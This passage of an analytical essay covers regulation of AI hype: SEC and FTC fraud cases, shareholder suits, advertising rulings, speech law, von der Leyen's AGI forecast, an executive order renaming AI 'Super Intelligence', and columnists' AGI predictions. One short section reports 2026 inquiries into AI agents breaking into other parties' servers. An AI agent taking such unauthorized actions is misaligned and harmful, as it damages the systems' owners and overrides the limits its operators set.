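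Presto sold speech recognition to fast-food restaurants. For a time, every unit it had installed used another company's technology, and it did not tell investors. When it switched some restaurants to its own system, it said the system needed no human order-takers. The SEC imposed no penalty because Presto cooperated with the investigation and took steps to fix the problem (SEC, 2025).

The allegations about Nate are more serious. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). He allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% when the true automation rate was "effectively zero", according to Quinn Emanuel. Call-centre workers in the Philippines placed the orders, and the government says he had them handle investors' purchases first so that the app would seem to work smoothly. The Justice Department announced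 parallel criminal charges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described his case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. A trial would be useful beyond this one company because the earlier civil cases were settled without anyone arguing in court about where legitimate enthusiasm ends and fraud begins.

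In most of these cases the government could establish whether call-centre workers were placing the orders, or whether a firm had the software it described, without a theory of intelligence. Quinn Emanuel places them in a longer line of cases that includes Nikola, a maker of electric and hydrogen lorries. Nikola had published a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill.

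Of these cases, GenesisAI is the closest to the promise of AGI, because its claims were partly about the future. The start-up raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people for a marketplace where customers could buy AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the marketplace stayed in a testing phase until 2022 and was never commercially viable. The waiting list of customers that the company claimed to have did not exist, and its valuation of more than $200 million came from the founder's subjective estimates. The SEC accused the company and its founder only of negligence.

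The case shows that a regulator can act against a company over a forecast, though regulators may act only in flagrant cases. GenesisAI gave precise revenue figures, and facts in its own records undermined them. A laboratory that says AGI will arrive in three years may have honest scientific reasons, and critics may have honest reasons to disagree. A regulator would find it much harder to show that the laboratory had no reasonable basis for its claim.

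The founder agreed to pay about $109,000 in total, roughly 2% of what GenesisAI had raised. Payments of this size are unlikely to deter a company that hopes to raise billions, but prison may do more to deter its executives. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company that made false claims about its fraud-detection AI when it went public, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. SEC (2026) reports that two-thirds of the standalone cases the agency filed in the year to September 2026 included charges against at least one individual.

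None of the companies in these cases was a leading AI laboratory, but the SEC's attention may be shifting. In October 2026 its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said it was examining AI companies' disclosures as investors worried about a bubble and about circular deals (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). In a circular deal, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Woodcock's main concern was that investors should "know what they're getting into". He was talking about money and risk, and did not accuse any company of exaggerating its progress towards AGI.

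### What shareholder lawsuits add

Investors can also sue companies directly, often through class actions. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 5 AI-related class actions filed in US federal courts in 2020, 7 in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025, and 15 in the first half of 2026.

These 15 suits made up 13% of the main group of securities class actions but $385 billion, or 73%, of the losses that Cornerstone measures. Cornerstone defines the loss as the fall in a company's market value around the day the alleged truth came out. Investors won't recover anything close to that amount, and a fall in value does not prove that anyone lied. Very large companies also dominate the totals. Two of the 15 suits account for $1.2 trillion on a second measure, which starts from the highest share price in the period.

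The count of lawsuits is a poor guide to how common exaggerated AI claims are. It includes suits about data centres and hardware as well as AI development, and some may concern costs or sales more than what a model can do. The count also depends on share prices. Sasha Aganin of Cornerstone told CFO Dive (2026) that when investors expect a company to grow quickly and it "hits a bump on the road", its shares may fall a lot and lawsuits may follow. The end of a boom would therefore lead to some lawsuits even if companies had been honest.

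Shareholder suits may reach firms that regulators have left alone. The lawyers who bring them usually take a share of any settlement, so they have good reason to pursue the largest companies. But these suits come after the loss. They can compensate an investor who bought shares because of a false claim, but they do little for a customer who relied on a faulty chatbot.

### Advertising bodies outside the courts

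The largest technology firms have faced more questions from the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for the American advertising industry. Companies follow its recommendations voluntarily, but if they refuse, it can refer them to the FTC.

In 2025 the National Advertising Division objected to Apple advertising its Apple Intelligence features as "Available Now", because some of them had not been released when the new iPhones went on sale. It also asked Google about a video that appeared to show its Gemini model responding smoothly to live speech and images, and Google stopped using the video.

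The division's review of Microsoft is the most useful for judging claims about AI at work. Microsoft had advertised that up to 75% of people who used its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. The division accepted that people had said this but found that it did not support a claim about actual productivity. People may feel faster because a tool is pleasant to use, even if they spend the time it saves correcting its mistakes. To support the stronger claim, Microsoft could have measured how long comparable employees took to finish the same work with and without Copilot.

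British rules resemble the FTC's. The Advertising Standards Authority expects advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. It issued guidance on AI claims in August 2026, and South Korea followed with a draft guideline in October.

### Inquiries into what AI systems did

In 2026 US and European authorities also looked into safety incidents at AI companies, including break-ins by AI agents. These inquiries are about conduct rather than marketing, so a company that described its model accurately could still face one if the model had broken into someone else's servers. The Workado case involved no break-in, only exaggerated claims about a program's accuracy.

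The two kinds of case overlap when a company makes promises about safety. If it told customers that its test systems were not connected to the internet when they were, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The same incident would then support complaints about both the break-in and the statement.

The FTC's disputed 2026 proposal on steering AI outputs is separate from AI washing, because it concerns the output users get from models rather than companies' claims about their models.

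### Free speech, opinions and forecasts

The US Constitution limits these rules. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may ban misleading advertising, but it needs a substantial reason to restrict truthful advertising and must not restrict it more than necessary. Speech outside advertising has stronger protection. For example, the government could not fine a researcher for wrongly arguing in an essay that today's models are already AGI, because the essay is part of a public debate.

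An executive's remarks to reporters at a product launch fall somewhere between advertising and fully protected speech. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that Nike's public statements about conditions in its factories could count as commercial speech, even though they were not ordinary advertisements. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without settling the question. A regulator who tried to punish a remark like "Welcome to the AGI era" would therefore have to overcome a free speech defense as well as the defense that the remark was puffery.

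A speaker can also phrase a claim about AI as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's share offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine its apparent basis. For example, a company president might tell investors, "I think we have reached AGI", after reading an internal study in which the model failed 70% of ordinary office tasks. Investors who didn't know about the study would wrongly assume that the best available evidence supported the president's opinion.

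A 1995 law gives listed companies a "safe harbour" from shareholder lawsuits over statements about the future. A company is protected if it attaches meaningful warnings to its forecast. Even without them, shareholders lose unless they can prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour does not stop the SEC from bringing a case.

The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public. This matters for laboratories such as OpenAI, which was preparing to go public when it launched Astra. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A laboratory that wrote "we expect to build AGI by 2029" in that document would want a serious basis for the date. Specific warnings would still help it, because courts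 had developed a similar protection before Congress passed the safe harbour. But the company would have less certainty.

The rules on offerings also restrict what executives say outside the offering document. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before Google went public. Because the interview might have counted as an improper sales pitch, Google added it to its offering document, which made the company legally responsible for the interview's contents. The SEC relaxed these rules the following year. A company that is not yet listed can now more safely keep publishing routine factual information for its customers, but the exemption does not cover its forecasts.

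Going public may therefore do more to restrain a laboratory's talk about AGI than any case the FTC or SEC has brought so far. The effect might not last, because the laboratory can use the safe harbour for later forecasts once its shares are trading. Investors have also had few chances to test the stricter rules on AI companies, since only one of the 15 class actions that Cornerstone Research counted in early 2026 included a claim about a registration document.

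### The word "AGI" itself

In the FTC and SEC cases described here, the companies had said that they used AI, or that their products could do a particular job, and the evidence contradicted those claims. None of the cases depended on the word "AGI", and no regulator appears to have punished anyone for calling a system AGI.

Formal proposals to restrict the word seem equally hard to find, and none appears to have come from a legislature, regulator or major campaign group. The superintelligence bill would not restrict advertising. Individual critics may well wish that companies would stop using the term, but critics of AI hype have asked for evidence, disclosure and the enforcement of existing law. The AI Now Institute, for example, wants companies to prove that their systems work as claimed.

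One reason may be that restricting a word requires an official definition. In the United States, a food company can label a product "organic" only if at least 95% of its ingredients meet the government's standard. Officials could write that standard because they could specify which pesticides and fertilisers a farmer may use. For an "AGI" label, they would have to decide which abilities count and how much. They could adopt Hendrycks and colleagues' test and reserve the label for a score of 100%, but that would mean taking sides in a scientific dispute. Companies could also switch to "superintelligence", which some already use.

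A disclosure rule would be easier to defend. It could let a company call its product AGI if the advertisement linked to the company's definition and test results. Customers would still have to judge whether the definition was good. But a company that meant "better than most adults at ten kinds of puzzle" would have to say so, and an office manager looking for payroll software could see that the tests had not covered payroll.

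The FTC could do part of what critics of AGI marketing ask without a new rule. It already expects companies to have evidence for objective claims, and in the DoNotPay case it applied that principle to a product that was supposed to replace a professional. But it lacks a suitable advertisement to challenge. OpenAI did not call Astra AGI on its product pages, and a company president's remarks to reporters would make a difficult first case. Cedar, the hypothetical laboratory that still advertises its old chatbot as AGI, would be a much easier target.

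## Officials and journalists who repeat the industry's forecasts and terms

When a company exaggerates what its AI can do, the FTC can ask for its evidence. The agency can't do this when a politician or columnist repeats the exaggeration, because neither is selling the product. Audiences may also trust these speakers more than they would a company. Critics can't use advertising law against politicians and columnists, so they have asked for retractions, better sources and clearer definitions.

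### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added, as quoted in *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, a press release from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL).

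After what her critics describe as a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that she had based the forecast on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later more than 200 had signed, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* by Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the signatories. The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, evaluate the marketing claims of AI products diligently, and seek impartial scientific evidence, but did not ask her to stop or slow any research.

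*AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces the start of the letter. The scientists called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" and dismissed the executives' claims as marketing that lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof". Asking for evidence is reasonable, but nobody can formally prove a forecast.

Their best argument is that relying on technology executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate AI companies (The National, 2025). An official who has learned what AI can do from Altman and Amodei, even if everything they told her was true, is badly placed to contradict them when they say a proposed rule is unworkable.

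RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports a Commission spokesperson's reply that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. The spokesperson said it meant only that AI had progressed faster than older forecasts, and that planning should not depend on predictions made five or ten years earlier. That is a sensible point about a seven-year budget. However, the spokesperson neither withdrew nor defended von der Leyen's remark about AI approaching "human reasoning", and instead denied predicting "human-level AI", which is a broader claim.

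### How the forecast turned out

Von der Leyen's forecast has held up well if "human reasoning" means solving hard, unfamiliar problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on prime numbers and new puzzle games show that by September 2026 it was better than most people at this kind of reasoning.

The forecast is harder to judge if "human reasoning" includes all the judgement people use at work, because OpenAI published no human scores to compare with Astra's on professional tasks. But von der Leyen said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and she was right on any ordinary reading of "approach". The scientists were too confident when they called her forecast inaccurate more than a year before it was due.

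They had a better case about how she reached it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will approach human reasoning next year, which is odds of 1 to 4. She believes that an AI executive would predict it 90% of the time if it was really coming, and 60% of the time if it was not, because the prediction attracts investors either way. One such prediction should multiply her odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5:

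0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%

If three executives made the prediction for independent reasons, she could multiply by 1.5 three times and reach about 46%. But the second and third predictions would add almost nothing if all three executives made them because they had the same interest in saying so. In either case, she would not be justified in telling a conference "we expect this".

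Impartial evidence might not have produced a better forecast, though. In AAAI's survey, published two months before the speech, most researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. An official who relied on that survey alone could easily have underestimated AI progress in 2026. Amodei and Altman also had information from testing their companies' models before anyone else had seen them. The Commission had good reason to listen to them, but it could also have consulted people with no stake in the answer and explained what it meant by "human reasoning".

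Shrishak and Birhane argue that speculation of this kind has already influenced European policy. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". This is a more serious example than the speech, because the plan guides public spending. Shrishak and Birhane are less persuasive about the costs. They cite the Commission's generative AI project, at about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million in cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft between 2020 and 2024. The project uses those contracts, but a large bureaucracy would have needed cloud computing anyway.

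Their figures on electricity matter more. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Doing so in six would require growth of about 20% a year. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the Dublin area's in 2023. Those data centres predate the speech and do much ordinary computing, so AI hype can't explain all of their demand. But a government that expects AGI soon may approve more data centres faster.

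### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

Von der Leyen repeated the industry's forecast, and Donald Trump adopted one of its terms as a name for all AI. On 29 September 2026 he signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. The order sets no deadline for agencies to make the change.

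The order does not change the law. It defines Super Intelligence as what an existing statute calls AI, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition includes spam filters, so federal agencies now class them as Super Intelligence. Agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants, and they must follow the order only as far as the law permits. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, but only Congress can enact one.

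Trump's stated reason for the name change is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the White House also objected in a fact sheet that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The poll is poor evidence that the public wanted a new name, because it didn't include the option of keeping "artificial intelligence".

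Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Sanders and Casar had released the text of their bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that Trump meant to undermine the bill, and he had given another reason for the order.

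Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord on the same day. According to Stanciuc, the signers of a document Trump posted online included Amodei and Huang, on whom von der Leyen had relied, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had welcomed the AGI era earlier that month.

The argument for the new name, "superintelligence", applies to the most capable models but not to simpler software such as spam filters. The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, long before any machine could hold a conversation, and people may reasonably want a different term for today's systems. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defended the change on these lines in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal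 agencies*, saying it acknowledged a revolution "already underway".

Lawyers have mostly worried about practical problems. Jennifer Dickey, an attorney at Dykema, writes in *AI by any other name?* that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, because federal documents will say "SI" while statutes, state laws and contracts continue to say "AI". For example, a hospital that has promised its patients to disclose every use of AI might receive a federal form asking about its use of SI. One list of software would currently cover both, but the hospital would need two if Congress later defined Super Intelligence more narrowly. The law firm Wiley warns in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal terms could also diverge from international industry standards.

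Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term. Giella reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would reserve "SI" for large language models at or near superintelligence, which would roughly restore its usual meaning.

Federal agencies have mostly complied, but some use both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". The State Department calls one project its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

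Critics of AI hype usually want officials to speak more modestly, but this order requires them to use a grander term. It could also help companies that exaggerate. Cedar, the imaginary laboratory that stops training but keeps advertising its old chatbot as AGI, could call the chatbot "Super Intelligence" and point out that the federal government uses the same term. Cedar would have a better excuse than it had in August, but the defence might still fail, because the FTC looks at what customers take a claim to mean, and many customers would expect something more intelligent than an old chatbot.

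### A ban on a term with two meanings

The order complicates efforts to ban superintelligence, because different people now use the word for very different systems.

| System | Trump's order | The bill's text, as reported | The preamble to the 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Super Intelligence | Not superintelligence | Not superintelligence |
| GPT-6 Astra | Super Intelligence | Open to dispute | Not superintelligence |
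| A system far better than every human at nearly every mental task | Super Intelligence | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |

If the bill became law, courts would apply the definition in its text, regardless of how agencies used the term on their websites. Congress could define the term differently in two statutes, as it has with other words. But if Congress also followed the order and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law, someone would have to check that no amendment accidentally extended a ban to software such as spam filters.

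Voters are more likely than judges to be confused. A parent whose child enters the White House's Super Intelligence competition may hear that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and conclude that he wants to ban the competition. Opponents of the bill could encourage the mistake without saying anything false by the government's definition. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has been using the same word to warn about a system a thousand times smarter than people. Pollsters will have to explain the term before they ask about it, or they won't know whether someone who opposes a ban wants to allow the kind of system Wang describes or a homework app.

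If Sanders and Casar reintroduce the bill, they could avoid some of this by describing its target as, for example, "AI that exceeds human ability". That would not settle which humans or which abilities they meant, but the public would not think they wanted to outlaw all AI. The bill's pause is less of a problem because it depends on a count of calculations.

The linguist Tony Thorne asks whether labels for technology should be decided by "consensus or decree" (Thorne, 2026, *Intelligence(s) rebranded*). A decree is quicker, but this one covers only federal agencies and has so far added another meaning to a word that already had several.

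### The columnists and Max Read

In spring 2025 several prominent American journalists urged readers to take AGI seriously. Ezra Klein of the New York Times wrote that "person after person", in AI laboratories and in government, had told him they expected AGI within two or three years. His colleague Kevin Roose argued that most people did not understand how big the changes in AI were, and the technology writer Casey Newton thought sceptics played down AI's abilities at their own risk. CJR's *Q&A* (2025) is a Columbia Journalism Review interview with the technology critic Max Read about these views.

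Read said he had trouble with the term "AGI" because "I don't think it means anything". It has no widely accepted definition that anyone could use to measure whether AGI had arrived. He thought people imagined a moment like Dr Frankenstein throwing the switch, when the whole world would agree that the machine was awake. In his view, this picture distracts readers from the slower adoption of AI already under way in businesses, universities and governments.

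He also thought that journalists who announce AGI help the companies raise money. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still had its AGI clause at the time, so he believed a columnist who treated AGI as real was doing Altman a favour.

Read compared language models to the printing press, as a possibly transformative way to store and search human knowledge. He accepted that people in the industry talk about AGI, but he wanted journalists to keep some distance from the people they cover.

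Klein, Roose and Newton can reply that nobody needs an exact definition to see that something important is coming. A mayor warned of a possible flood doesn't wait for hydrologists to agree on how many centimetres of water count as one. If AI may soon do much of the work people now do at a computer, governments need years to prepare schools, taxes and unemployment benefits. A reporter who waits for conclusive evidence will warn them too late. It would also be strange for a columnist to hear the same prediction from many well-informed people and not tell readers.

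Roose's forecast has held up especially well. In early 2025 few readers would have expected Astra's work in number theory so soon. Klein's sources could still be right, since their two to three years will end between March 2027 and March 2028. Read was right that there would be no single moment of agreement, as Brockman later acknowledged.

The main weakness in the columnists' argument is that the people who told Klein AGI was about to arrive may not have meant the same thing by the term. Salvaggio contrasts two chief executives' definitions. Amodei's is a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI suggests a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, which a good trading program might do without knowing any biology. If Klein's sources used different definitions, they were making different predictions, and he could not count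 them as agreeing. Sources in government are also less independent than they seem if they got their forecasts from the laboratories, as von der Leyen did.

Klein could have addressed this by asking each source what the system would be able to do and by when. "By 2028, software will do most of what a junior accountant does" is at least as alarming as "AGI is coming", and readers could check it in 2028. Accountants would also know that the warning applied to them. The columnists could therefore have met Read's demand for precision while giving up very little, and their warning would have been more useful.

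### What critics can ask of someone who is not selling

Nobody can force a politician to retract a forecast, but a legislature can require officials who use one to justify spending to publish its source and whether that source has a financial interest. The Commission eventually disclosed that von der Leyen had relied on three executives for her forecast. Under such a rule, she could still have made the same speech, but her audience would have known at once whose prediction it was.

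A similar legal duty for newspapers would be a bad idea, and in the United States it would probably violate the constitutional protection of the press. Editors can set their own rules, such as requiring reporters who quote a prediction of AGI to include the speaker's definition. The executive order is easier to change than either, since a later president can revoke it.

Shrishak and Birhane go further and urge policymakers to stop "unscientific discourse" about AGI and superintelligence. This is good advice if it means that officials should stop repeating unsupported forecasts. But if it means avoiding the subject, it would silence Sanders as well as von der Leyen, because a senator can't propose a ban on superintelligence without talking about it.
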